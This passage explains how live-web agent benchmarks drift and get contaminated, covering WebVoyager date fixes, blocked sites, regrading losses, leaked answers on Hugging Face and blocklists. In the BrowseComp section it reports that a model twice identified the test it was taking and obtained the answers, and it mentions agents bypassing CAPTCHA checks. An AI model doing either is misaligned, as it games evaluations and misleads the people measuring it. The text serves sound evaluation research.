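| A site differs by place or hour | noise if every model runs from one place and at mixed hours; otherwise an advantage for some | another language or currency, or a consent banner on the first page |
| Search rankings shift | mostly noise, but harder on models that open only the first result | the same query returns different addresses |
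| A site blocks automated visitors | can favour models that send few requests or run early | nearly empty pages, and final answers that mention a security check |

### The WebVoyager audit

These changes have built up in WebVoyager, the set of 643 tasks on 15 live sites, which its makers no longer maintain. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues audited it in *Emergence WebVoyager* (March 2026). Two annotators independently checked every task, and the team compared how earlier evaluations had run the tasks.

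They found 11 shortcomings, five of them in the tasks. No rule requires a task to be done on its website, some instructions are ambiguous, more than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, and some depend on the time of day. About 15% of the tasks are so easy that a model could answer them from memory or with one search. The other six shortcomings concern how evaluators run the test: where they run it from, how they treat blocked pages, how they grade, what they accept as success, which tasks they change or drop, and how little they report.

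Fixed dates are the clearest case of drift. A hotel site doesn't offer rooms for a night that has passed, so a task set in January 2024 became impossible once that month was over. Evaluators have moved such dates forward by different amounts. The developers of one agent, Agent-E, added eight months. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of how to train small web agents, moved the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks by three years. Many other evaluators don't explain what they did. The choice affects difficulty, because on many booking sites the agent has to click through a calendar one month at a time.

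Akkil and colleagues replaced the fixed dates in the tasks with relative ones, which a script converts to actual dates on the day of the test. In one of their examples, the agent has to find a hotel in Bali with free WiFi and air conditioning.

| Version | Website | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Original | not specified | 1 to 4 January 2024 |
| Rewritten | Booking.com | from 20 days after today to 24 days after today |
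| Filled in for a run | Booking.com | 20 to 24 May 2025 |

The new task can't expire because of its date, and the trip is always equally far ahead, though the rewriting also made the stay one night longer. The task's difficulty still depends on the day it is run. In a 30-day month, a date 20 days ahead falls in the next month on two-thirds of the possible run days, so the agent needs an extra click in the calendar. On 1 December, the agent has to look for a room over Christmas, when fewer hotels have space. Relative dates therefore work best when all the models run on the same days.

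The team rewrote the tasks that depended on the time of day. One task was to find locksmiths in Texas City that were open now but not open 24 hours. In the new version, the locksmiths must be open at 10 a.m., so the time of the run and the agent's time zone no longer matter.

The audit also lists 11 published WebVoyager results. Only three state where the runs took place, and only three explain how they counted blocked pages. Here are four of the 11:

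| Agent | Tasks | Location | Blocked pages | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | India | count as failures | 73.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | unknown | unknown | 85.8% |
| Browser Use | 588 | unknown | unknown | 89% |
| Operator | unknown | unknown | unknown | 87% |

Browser Use dropped 55 of the 643 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues considered many of them merely difficult. It scored 89% on the remaining 588, or about 523 successes. If it had failed all 55 dropped tasks, its score would have been 81%. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for example by changing a search for a cookie recipe with five stars to a search for one with at least 4.5. Old tasks need updating, but when each developer updates them alone, that developer's agent tends to score higher.

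### Why Operator has two scores

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* reports 87.0% on WebVoyager for the model behind Operator. When Akkil and colleagues tested Operator on their revised version of the benchmark, it scored 68.6%. The tasks, the rules and the time of the runs all differed, so the 18-point gap doesn't show how much the web changed or whether OpenAI overstated its result.

The revised set has 535 tasks. The team removed easy questions, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres, and added harder ones, such as finding a profit target in an Adobe press release. About 10% of the new set needs deeper reasoning, longer navigation or information that changes. OpenAI had also dropped some of the original tasks, and the audit lists their number as unknown.

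A rough calculation suggests that the new tasks explain only part of the drop in Operator's score. Suppose that 15% of OpenAI's tasks were easy and that Operator solved all of them. It then solved 72 of every 85 remaining tasks, or 84.7%, so removing the easy ones would lower its score by only about 2 points. If it also failed all the harder tasks that make up 10% of the new set, its score would be about 76%. Even under that pessimistic assumption, other edits, stricter rules and changes on the sites would have to account for about 8 points.

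The revised benchmark has stricter rules. An agent has to succeed on the named site, whereas in the original it could look for the answer on another site if it got stuck. Two researchers reviewed each task and its written criteria for success. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs) on a site that the task needs. A failed run may be repeated if the cause was external, such as an outage, but not if the agent made a mistake or crashed.

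The browser was probably similar in both tests. OpenAI ran the benchmark in Operator's own browser because the model navigates with the visible search bar and the back and forward buttons (*CUA eval extra information*, 2025).

OpenAI published its notes in January 2025. The dates in the Bali example suggest that it was run around 30 April 2025. If the other runs took place at about that time, the sites had at least three months to change. OpenAI may also have updated Operator during that period. To separate these causes, a tester would have to run the old and new tasks under both sets of rules in the same week.

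Operator's results also varied by website, from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. The overall score therefore depends on how many tasks each site contributes. The revised benchmark has 35 tasks for each site and 45 for search engines.

### What expired tasks do to a score

Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) measured how fast tasks expire in *WebCanvas*. They checked 780 tasks from Mind2Web, a set based on recorded visits to real websites, about a year after its release. They had already excluded tasks that mentioned particular dates or times, but 96 of the 780 (12%) no longer worked on the live sites.

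Suppose an agent solves 80% of valid tasks and fails every expired one. If 12% of the tasks expire in a year and the agent doesn't change, its score falls to

$$0.80 \times (1 - 0.12) = 0.704,$$

or 70.4%. A better agent, one that solves 88% of valid tasks, would score 77.4% on the same ageing set. Next to the old agent's 80% from the year before, it would look worse.

If both agents run in the same week, the better one still leads, but by about 7 points instead of 8. Expired tasks also waste time and money, because agents tend to spend longer on tasks they fail, as Akkil and colleagues found with Operator.

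An agent sometimes passes a task that looks impossible. *Back to Basics* removed 107 WebVoyager tasks that were impossible, outdated or on a blocked site, but the judge had accepted 17 of the agent's attempts at them. Some tasks removed this way may still be possible, and the judge may sometimes accept a wrong answer. If the same share of expired tasks counted as solved, the agent in the example would score 72.3% instead of 70.4%.

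The rate at which tasks expire also varies. Pan and colleagues kept 542 tasks after checking them, and seven expired in the next three months. That is about 5% a year, which would lower the 80% agent's score to 76% after one year. Yuan and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half of Mind2Web's original tasks were outdated within two years, which would lower the same agent's score to about 40% after two years. Part of the difference probably comes from tasks with fixed dates. A tester therefore has to check the tasks and can't correct an old score with a standard rate.

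### New designs

During the same three months, the team found 11 more tasks that were still possible but now required a different sequence of steps from the one recorded. A person might hardly notice such a change, but it can distort a comparison between models more than an expired task does, because one model may find the new path and another may not.

*TimeWarp* tested this with an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs that imitate different periods of the web. The tasks and data were the same in every design. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of two small open models that received screenshots with numbered elements.

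| Design | Qwen-3 VL 8B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, oldest | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 21.4 | 14.8 |
| 5, present-day | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| 6, minimal | 21.0 | 14.5 |

Gemma leads on the three oldest designs and Qwen on the other three, so a redesign alone can reverse a ranking. The effect also depends on the harness. Qwen's scores on its best and worst designs differ by 18.8 points with numbered screenshots, but by only 7.4 with HTML and 8.1 with the accessibility tree. The designs span several decades, so an ordinary redesign would probably have a smaller effect, and larger models may be less affected.

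Training on particular pages can make a model more sensitive to changes in their design. In the same study, training a text model on the oldest design raised its score on that design only from 22.0% to 23.0%, and roughly halved its score on the present-day design, from 18.8% to 9.7%.

Pan and colleagues saw a similar pattern on real sites with MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's stored pages in 2023. On a sample of 40 tasks, MindAct predicted 44.3% of the steps correctly on stored pages, and GPT-4 predicted 28.4%. On the live sites in 2024, MindAct reached 25.5% of the required steps and GPT-4 reached 41.1%. The two tests measure success differently, so only the models' ranking can be compared, and it reversed. The live test also gives agents more freedom in how they reach a goal, which may have helped GPT-4.

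### Place, hour and search results

The same site can be easier to use from one country than from another. Akkil and colleagues note that the sports site ESPN shows or hides ice hockey on its home page depending on the visitor's location. Amazon also changes its language by location, and sites in the European Union may have to ask for consent to cookies before showing anything else.

Pan and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 from three countries on 104 tasks, using Chrome on Windows each time. It solved 16.5% from the United States, 8.65% from the United Kingdom and 21.2% from Singapore. The drop of almost 8 points between the United States and the United Kingdom was larger than the 6.6-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the American tests. Repeated American runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, so the British drop probably wasn't due to chance. It is less clear whether the higher Singapore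 score was. Consent banners may explain some of the British drop, but the study doesn't test this, and it doesn't show whether stronger models' scores fall as much.

Evaluators can make the comparison fairer by running every model from the same country and reporting which one. Akkil and colleagues recommend an American address, though the scores then apply to the American versions of the sites. Some commercial agents run on their makers' own servers, so evaluators can't always choose the country. Even within one city, a site may show visitors different designs while it tests a new one.

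The time of day affects tasks that involve opening times, live scores or stock levels. These differences are mostly noise if every model runs at a mixture of hours, but if one model always runs at night, they can consistently help or hurt it.

Search rankings are harder to control because the search company can change them at any time. A model that opens only the first result depends heavily on the order, while one that tries several queries has more chances to find the right page. *K-BrowseComp* tested two search providers, and its findings suggest that different search results can affect some models much more than others. Changes from week to week are probably smaller than the difference between two search engines.

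The harness has to record every query with its full list of results so that testers can notice such changes. Testers can also send the same few queries each day and compare the lists. Asking for more results makes small shifts in their order matter less, but fills more of the model's context.

### Sites that block automated visitors

Some sites detect programs and show them a CAPTCHA or an error instead of the page. Blocking often depends on the tester's network and on how many requests have come from it. Two testers with the same agent and the same tasks can therefore get different scores.

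*Back to Basics* gives a rare account of this problem and states a rule for excluding blocked sites from Online-Mind2Web. The study ran all 300 tasks once with each of two versions of its agent. It then excluded every site where the agent's final answer mentioned a block in at least half of the runs. CAPTCHAs on login pages didn't count, because a task may not need an account. The rule removed nine sites, which accounted for 20 tasks. The agent reported a block in all eight runs on Google Shopping and nine of 16 on drugs.com, but in only five of the 560 runs on the remaining sites.

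On WebVoyager, the problem was mostly limited to Cambridge Dictionary, where nearly every visit led to a check from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. The check appeared in the final answer of 93% of the runs on that site, but in at most 2.4% on any other. Such a difference is easy to find in the logs as long as the models report the block instead of making up an answer.

How a tester counts the 43 dictionary tasks can change an agent's WebVoyager score by several points. Suppose an agent solves 480 of the 600 tasks on the other 14 sites. Its score is 74.7% if the dictionary tasks count as failures, as they would for Agent-E, and 80% if the tester excludes them. Under Akkil and colleagues' rule, a person would solve the CAPTCHA and let the agent continue, so the score would depend on how many of the dictionary tasks the agent then solved.

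The agent in *Back to Basics* scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% on the 536 left after blocked, impossible and outdated ones were removed. On Online-Mind2Web, the exclusions raised the score only from 25.7% to 26.1%. *Back to Basics* warns that its results are not comparable with scores on the full sets.

The rule has weaknesses. It excluded six of the nine sites on the basis of two runs of a single task each, and at one of those six only one run was blocked. The list also applies only to one network in one period. But the study removed whole sites rather than single runs and applied the same list to every configuration, which prevents a tester from excusing a favoured model's failures one at a time.

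Blocking can also depend on the order of the runs. *Back to Basics* found that checks became more frequent as more requests came from one address. If a tester runs several models in turn from the same address, the later ones may be blocked more often, and a model that opens many pages may trigger more blocks. On Online-Mind2Web, the study therefore allowed only one run per site at a time and waited two minutes before starting the next.

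A written rule also needs to cover what the model may do when a site checks for bots. OpenAI designed Operator to hand CAPTCHAs to the user, so in an unattended test it may stop. Another agent may try to get past the check, which would raise its score but break some sites' rules. *Back to Basics* forbids this, although its browser identified itself as an ordinary desktop browser and hid the setting that reveals automation. Testers who don't hide that setting will probably be blocked more often.

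### Grading the same runs a month later

Changes on the web can affect a score even after a run has ended. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a benchmark of 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a bag under $75 suitable for a full day's hiking. The agent may choose any bag that meets the requirements and must cite the pages it relied on. During grading, a program opens those pages and a language model checks whether they support the agent's claims.

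The team graded the same set of finished runs three times. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. The agents' answers did not change, so the drop had to come from either changes in the web or noise in the grading.

To measure grading noise, the team graded one complete set of 77 runs five times. The averages ranged from 85.52% to 86.26%, a spread of 0.74 points. The 6-point drop after 20 days is eight times as large as that spread, and the drop after 30 days is ten times as large. The repeat gradings must come from a different set of runs, since their scores are much higher, and lower-scoring runs may be noisier. But even in a separate test on 50 runs with an average near 50%, the grade of a single run varied by only about 1.4 points, so grading noise is very unlikely to explain the drop.

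This probably happened because the cited pages had changed. A price may have risen, or a flat may have become unavailable. Some pages may also have disappeared or blocked the grading program. When the benchmark can't open a cited page, it treats the claim as unverified rather than false, but this can still lower the score.

A loss of 6 points in score can lower a pass rate by more than 6 points. Huang and colleagues count a task as passed only if it scores at least 85% and no part of it scores very badly. Taking 5 points off every run would be much like raising the threshold to 90%, which lowers the pass rate in their main results from 31.7% to 18.4%. Real losses are uneven, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that grading one model immediately and another three weeks later could put the second at a serious disadvantage.

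Rankings were more stable. The team ran three agents in the Codex harness twice, 30 days apart, and graded all three at the same time in each round. Average scores didn't fall systematically, because the second-round agents worked with the current pages. The order of the three stayed the same, as did 299 of the 342 single-task comparisons between agents (87.4%). Some of the 43 reversals are probably due to chance, since an agent rarely does equally well twice.

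This is encouraging, but it covers only three agents in one harness, and the gaps between their scores were large compared with the changes from round to round. It doesn't show that two models a point apart would keep their order.

### Timing the runs and rechecking the tasks

The best way to protect a comparison from site changes is to interleave the models. The tester runs each task with every model before starting the next task, and varies the order of the models each time. If a site changes halfway through the test, all the models lose roughly the same tasks. If two models are tested three months apart instead, and tasks break at the rate in Pan and colleagues' sample, the later model's score would fall about 2.5 points below a true success rate of 80%.

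Interleaving sends many requests to the same site in a short time, so the runs need breaks between them. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site. With six models, five minutes per run and a two-minute break after each run, one site takes about 30 hours. Tests on different sites can run in parallel, so the whole test could fit into two days. It would take longer with slow agents, and in the Emergence audit, Operator's task times ranged from 29 seconds to almost 23 minutes.

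Testers can't interleave runs of a model that doesn't exist yet, so when a new model appears, the cleanest solution is to run the older ones again alongside it. If that costs too much, rerunning a single older model gives an estimate of how much the web has changed. The estimate is rough because those changes may affect the new model differently, and the method fails if the provider has changed or retired the older model.

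Before each round, the tester should also check that every task still works. Pan and colleagues partly automated this step. They recorded the actions that solved each task, replayed them at intervals and had people examine the recordings that failed. They repaired or removed 18 tasks in three months, with about half as much human work per task as the original annotation. People still need to check the failures because a recorded path can break while the task remains possible.

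When a task has to be removed from the benchmark, Akkil and colleagues recommend recalculating all earlier scores without it. Old and new results then cover the same tasks, but this requires developers to publish a result for every task. The recalculated scores still come from different dates, so recalculating corrects for expired tasks but not for sites that have become harder to use.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, tried to leave little time for drift by annotating and testing each task within about a week. Their benchmark, in a version from August 2026, has 420 tasks, each spanning several websites. At a rate of 12% a year, roughly one of the 420 tasks would expire in a week.

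They also chose tasks that should last. The instructions use relative periods instead of fixed dates and ranges instead of exact values, and most tasks don't depend on one answer that could easily change. They started with 139 popular websites and removed those that blocked automated access or required a login, leaving 108. This keeps access problems from being mistaken for model errors, but it also excludes sites that people use every day.

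The one-week interval can't protect later tests from changes to the web. The five commercial agents ran in November and December 2025, so the tasks were at least eight months old by August 2026. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that scores will drift, and they publish the annotation date of each public task along with stored copies of some pages. They also advise testers to report the date of every evaluation. Readers can use the dates to see when two results come from different versions of the web, though not to correct the scores.

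## When the answer is already published or remembered

Content drift usually makes an old test harder, but the test becomes easier when people post the questions and answers online or when newer models learn more of the facts in training. In either case, a model can give the right answer without doing the search that the tester wants to measure.

One GAIA question asks about enrolment in an acne trial, and its answer is 90. A model's search might return a page that lists GAIA's questions with their answers, which is called search-time contamination. The model might instead recall the number from its training data, or start with 90 as a guess and open the trial's registry page only to check it. The judge marks the answer correct in all three cases.

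If a model copies a published answer, the log shows the address of the page it came from, but if the model remembers the answer, the log may show nothing. Guessing an answer and then confirming it looks like a short, efficient search, and often is one. A user with a real question wouldn't mind this, but it becomes a problem when a tester reads the score as a measure of how well the model finds things it doesn't know.

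### Test answers on Hugging Face

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. In May and June 2025 they ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks that test knowledge and reasoning more than browsing. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions written by experts, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has 448 science questions. They ran each GPQA question four times.

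The team logged every source that the agents retrieved and checked the addresses with a short program. It flagged an attempt if an address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, such as "hle" or "gpqa". Hugging Face is a site where researchers share models and datasets, and other users had uploaded their own copies of the benchmarks there, with answers. These are the shares of attempts that the program flagged:

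| | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.4% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

The study reports this as roughly 3% of questions. The check is crude and can produce both false positives and false negatives. The letters "hle" also occur in "athlete", so it would count a Hugging Face dataset about athletes as a leak, and it would miss a copy of the exam on any other site.

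A flagged address doesn't prove that the agent used the answer. On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on flagged questions than on the rest, but the flagged questions may simply have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore ran the flagged questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak raised the overall HLE score by about

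$$0.034 \times 15 \approx 0.5 \text{ points}.$$

Half a point is small next to the gain from search, which roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE. It matters more when comparing agents, because the leak didn't reach all of them. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using their own search tools, almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspect that some of those tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The half point would then give Perplexity's agents an advantage.

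### Meeting an answer and using it

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished search results whose address points to a benchmark, retrieved pages that contain the question but not the answer, and retrieved pages that contain both. Most of their tests used Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent with public weights, on six sets of medical questions.

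Suspicious addresses alone predicted little. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the agent scored 88.0% when its searches returned such an address and 92.8% when they didn't. But on MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent did clearly better when it reached a page with the answer, which happened for 507 of 2,089 questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with 85% of the others.

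As roughly estimated from the published counts, the leaks raised the agent's overall MedMCQA score by about 2.5 points if it would otherwise have done as well on the 507 questions as on the rest. If it would otherwise have scored only 72% on them, its score with search switched off, the gain was about 5.4 points.

The study's main estimate, that scores are inflated by up to 4%, looks too high. It comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in HLE and matches the gap between the agent's full score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions without a suspicious address. But the agent reached a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, which can add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the questions with and without a suspicious address.

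A strong model may also find an answer that it already knew. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can have changed its score very little.

Sometimes it is debatable whether a page is a leak. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, encountered no leaked answers on MedQA but encountered them on 78% of questions from PubMedQA. PubMedQA's questions come from PubMed articles, so an honest search for evidence would lead to the same articles.

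Leaks also occur on benchmarks made for browsing. The HAL team used a language model to search their logs for shortcuts and checked a sample of its findings by hand. They identified eight AssistantBench cases in which an agent had found the reference answer on Hugging Face or in an arXiv paper. Some agents raised their accuracy on this benchmark by guessing from common patterns instead of completing the search.

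### Anthropic's corrected BrowseComp scores

In March 2026, Anthropic reviewed its BrowseComp runs with an improved detector and corrected the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table combines these corrections.

| | Runs flagged | Still correct when rerun | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 8 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | not rerun | 83.97% | 83.73% |
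| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 5 | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | not rerun | 74.72% | 74.01% |

The problem affected only 11 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions (0.9%), so the corrections are small. The Sonnet team's drop equals seven questions, one more than the six that failed the rerun.

The Opus figures suggest that a team of agents runs into leaks more often than a single agent, perhaps because a team can search more. The Sonnet figures, 11 and 9, differ little. The single-agent counts also include only cases that an earlier check missed, so their true totals may be higher.

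Anthropic also blocked the leaks and reran the flagged questions for the teams, but simply marked the single agents' flagged answers wrong. Eight of the Opus team's 11 flagged answers were still correct without the leak, so the single agents would probably have recovered some of theirs too. If Sonnet as a single agent had recovered answers at the same rate as the Sonnet team, it would have regained about four of its nine flagged answers, or 0.3 points.

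Anthropic reported that in two of the Opus team's 11 cases, the model identified the test it was taking and obtained the answers. Testers therefore have to watch for both models that search for the test and pages that happen to reveal the answers.

### Searches that leave pages behind

Anthropic's review also described a less obvious kind of contamination. Some online shops automatically create a page for each search a visitor makes. The page's address contains the search words, and the page stays online, where search engines can index it.

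Suppose a model guesses that the answer to a question is a certain novel. It searches a bookshop's site for the title and three clues from the question, and the site creates a page for that search. Weeks later, another model searches the web for the same clues and finds that page, whose address includes the title. The second model can now see the first model's guess, even though the page contains no answer from the benchmark.

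*Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a commentary on Anthropic's review, compares these pages with the scent trails ants leave for one another. It predicts that the traces will build up with every round of testing, and that models will keep finding them because the same question tends to produce similar searches. It also suggests that such pages probably make a model more confident that it is taking a test.

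The mechanism is plausible, but its effect on scores is unknown. One reader of the commentary asked how a later agent would benefit, and there is no clear answer yet. An earlier guess may be wrong and mislead the next model. In a comparison, run order is probably the larger risk, since a model tested last would find more traces than one tested first. Interleaving the models would spread the traces more evenly and also protect against content drift.

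### How much of BrowseComp models already know

Even if every leaked answer is removed, models still know some answers from training. To measure this, *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026), from researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu, tested six models on BrowseComp without tools. MiniMax M2.5 scored highest, at 44.5%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest, at 20.4%.

These figures count a question as solved if any of four attempts is correct. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* omits this condition when it reports that MiniMax solved 44.5% of questions from memory. Its average accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 11.1%, if it solved each of those questions only once in four tries, to 44.5%. The prompt also told models to make their best guess when uncertain, which raises scores compared with letting them abstain.

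The team then tested models with a search tool that couldn't help them. They removed every document that supported a correct answer from BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed document collection, leaving only documents that were irrelevant or merely looked relevant. Across six models, the average score, again counting the best of four attempts, fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. MiniMax's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

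The team concludes that models use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and get lost when nothing confirms them, but other explanations are possible. The collection still contained documents that the benchmark's makers had chosen because they look relevant, and these would mislead a careful researcher too. The prompts probably also contributed. The prompt without tools included an instruction to commit to a guess, whereas the default search prompt includes instructions to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. A model that drops a guess because it finds no evidence loses points here, although many users would want it to do that.

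The logs provide more direct evidence. In every model, more than half of the queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned a supporting document, the four models in this analysis used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. This low use of evidence is a weakness, but the origin of the queries is harder to interpret, because people also do research by forming a hypothesis and testing it.

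### New questions about recent facts

To test search without this help from memory, the same team wrote 335 new questions that each depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before they built the benchmark. The facts come from six regularly updated sources, including a film database, a register of software vulnerabilities and a list of earthquakes. The team excluded widely reported events, which models might learn quickly, and answers that could still change, such as a film's total earnings.

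For each question, reviewers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if the older pages were enough to answer it. Three other people then tried to solve each remaining question with a search engine, and the team dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, scores ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4. The study describes these scores as 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, but in its results for 11 models they are 13.8 to 35.8 points lower, with an average of 28.6.

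The order of the models also changed. GLM 5.1 fell from fourth place to seventh, and DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to sixth. The study reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two benchmarks (1 would mean an identical order), compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Most of the change comes from DeepSeek v3.2. Without it, the correlation is 0.92, calculated from the published scores of the other ten models. The same three models lead both lists, though Seed 2.0 and GPT-5.4 swap first and second place.

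### Memory or harder questions

The drop could mean that models had relied on memory, or that the new questions are harder to research. The team's main evidence against the second explanation is that people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time.

This makes a large difference in difficulty less likely, but questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. Search engines may index obscure new pages poorly, and all the models used the same search service. A person can also use a database page whose filters and tables a harness turns into confusing text.

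The closed-book scores allow a rough check on how much of the drop comes from memory. Suppose that a model with search always answers the share $k$ of BrowseComp questions that it can also answer from memory. Suppose also that it solves the rest at the rate $s$, its score on the new questions. Its BrowseComp score would then be $k + (1-k)s$, and the drop to $s$ would be

$$k + (1-k)s - s = k(1-s).$$

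For GLM 5.1, $k$ is 0.233 and $s$ is 0.339, so memory accounts for $0.233 \times (1 - 0.339) = 0.154$, or 15.4 points. The table gives the same calculation for all six models with a closed-book score on BrowseComp-Plus.

| | Closed-book score, best of four | BrowseComp | New questions | Drop | Part explained by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 | 15.4 |
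| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 | 32.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 | 13.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 | 13.9 |

Remembered answers could account for nearly all of MiniMax's drop but only 45% to 60% of the other models' drops. These estimates are on the high side, because the calculation counts a question as known if the model answered it correctly in at least one of four tries.

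Partial memory probably explains some of the remaining drop. A model that can't name the answer may still know which country, decade or profession to search for, and that knowledge helps much less with events from the past three months. Leaked answers may also have raised some of the BrowseComp scores. Questions or pages that are harder for models would account for the rest. The published results can't separate these causes, so the whole drop isn't a measure of memory.

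### What a blocklist removes

The most common defence against leaked answers is a blocklist, a list of addresses that the harness will not search or open. Anthropic published the one it used for Opus 4.6 on HLE. It has 27 entries, including all of Hugging Face, the exam's own website, several sites where students share coursework, and individual posts on X and Hacker News. The harness blocks any address that contains one of the entries.

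Such a list can cover only known leaks. Pages that shops create from search queries are especially hard to list because new ones keep appearing on sites that models also need for legitimate searches.

A blocklist also removes pages that have nothing to do with the test. One of Anthropic's entries is "hf.co", a short form of Hugging Face's address, which also matches every site whose name ends in "hf.com". Another is "last-exam", which would block a student's blog post about a last exam. The broad entries probably matter more. They could block course notes that would help with a chemistry question, or the Hugging Face page for a language model that a question is about. The model being tested then has to find that information elsewhere or do without it.

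A lower score after blocking can therefore mean that the model lost leaked answers, useful pages or both. The drop of about 15% that Han and colleagues measured is ambiguous in the same way, because they blocked all of Hugging Face and not just the copied benchmarks.

The test with a date filter is even harder to interpret. It limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, which should exclude every later copy of the answers. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, but the filter had also removed newer pages that explain the subject without copying the benchmark. Some pages lack the dates the filter relies on, so it may also have let some copies through.

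A tester can estimate the blocklist's side effects by applying it to questions with no leak in the logs. If scores on those questions fall too, the list is removing useful pages. In a comparison, every model also needs the same list. This is hard when each model uses its maker's own search service, because the makers may block different sites.

### Reviewing the logs

Log review can catch leaks that a blocklist misses. A program can search the retrieved pages for the exact wording of the question, and a language model can then check whether those pages also contain the answer. On one medical benchmark, the detector built by Wang and colleagues found 83% of the leaks that people had marked, with no false alarms. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every HLE run and had people check the runs it flagged, but the first version of this review missed three cases.

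Reviewers need the full log, but many commercial research products return only a summary and a list of links. Even with the full log, reviewers can't tell whether the model already knew the answer. A run that ends after one or two searches hints that it did. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that many BrowseComp runs end that quickly, and that far fewer do on its own new questions. But a quick run may also mean that the question was easy to search for.

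The tester also needs a rule for flagged runs. Marking them wrong is easy but penalises a model that would have solved the question anyway. Rerunning them with the leaked page blocked is fairer, as Anthropic's team results show, provided the tester does this for every model.

### Private and fresh questions

Keeping questions private prevents people from copying them, and restricting downloads is less effective. HLE and GPQA required users to request access on Hugging Face, but people with access uploaded public copies. Both benchmarks also contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the data and exclude it from training, but Han and colleagues found copies with the canary removed.

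A fully private test is safer, but outsiders can't check its questions for mistakes. The questions also leave the tester's computer during every run. The model's provider receives them in the prompt, which is why ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5. The search engine receives parts of them as queries, and if a shop turns such a query into a public page, that part of the question is online. The stigmergy commentary suggests sending searches through an isolated environment that leaves nothing on the public web. A fixed web would do this, and the tester could also remove known leaks from it.

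Fresh questions are the strongest protection against models answering from memory, but that protection doesn't last. The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* have been on Hugging Face since its release. Their newest facts were at most 90 days old when the team built the set in the spring of 2026, and the training data of later models may include them. To keep such a test current, someone has to pay people to write and check new questions every few months.

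*EvoBrowseComp* (2026) automates this work. One agent writes questions from recent web pages, another filters out facts that are unreliable or too widely known, and a third looks for shortcuts in the reasoning. Leading models score below 50% on these questions with web tools and below 11% without them. The 11% limit is well above the 2% for the questions written by people, so the automatic process may let through more questions that a model can guess. Each new edition has different questions, so testers have to run an old model and a new one on the same edition to compare them.

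### Closed-book baselines

The easiest check is to run every model without web access and publish the closed-book score next to the normal one. This gives readers an idea of how much memory contributes to the normal score, though it doesn't prevent any shortcut.

Some benchmark makers use closed-book runs to remove questions in advance. *RECON* (2026), a test of how well agents use long stored records, gave its 1,604 questions to three models without the records and dropped the 190 (11.8%) that at least two of them answered correctly. This filter accounts only for what those three models knew at the time. It can also slightly favour models from other makers, because questions they can answer from memory are more likely to stay in the test.

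The baseline depends on the wording of the prompt. *RECON* told the models to abstain when they weren't confident, while *LiveBrowseComp* told them to guess. These two kinds of baseline aren't comparable, because telling models to guess gives a better idea of how many questions they could get right without searching, while telling them to abstain comes closer to measuring what they reliably know.

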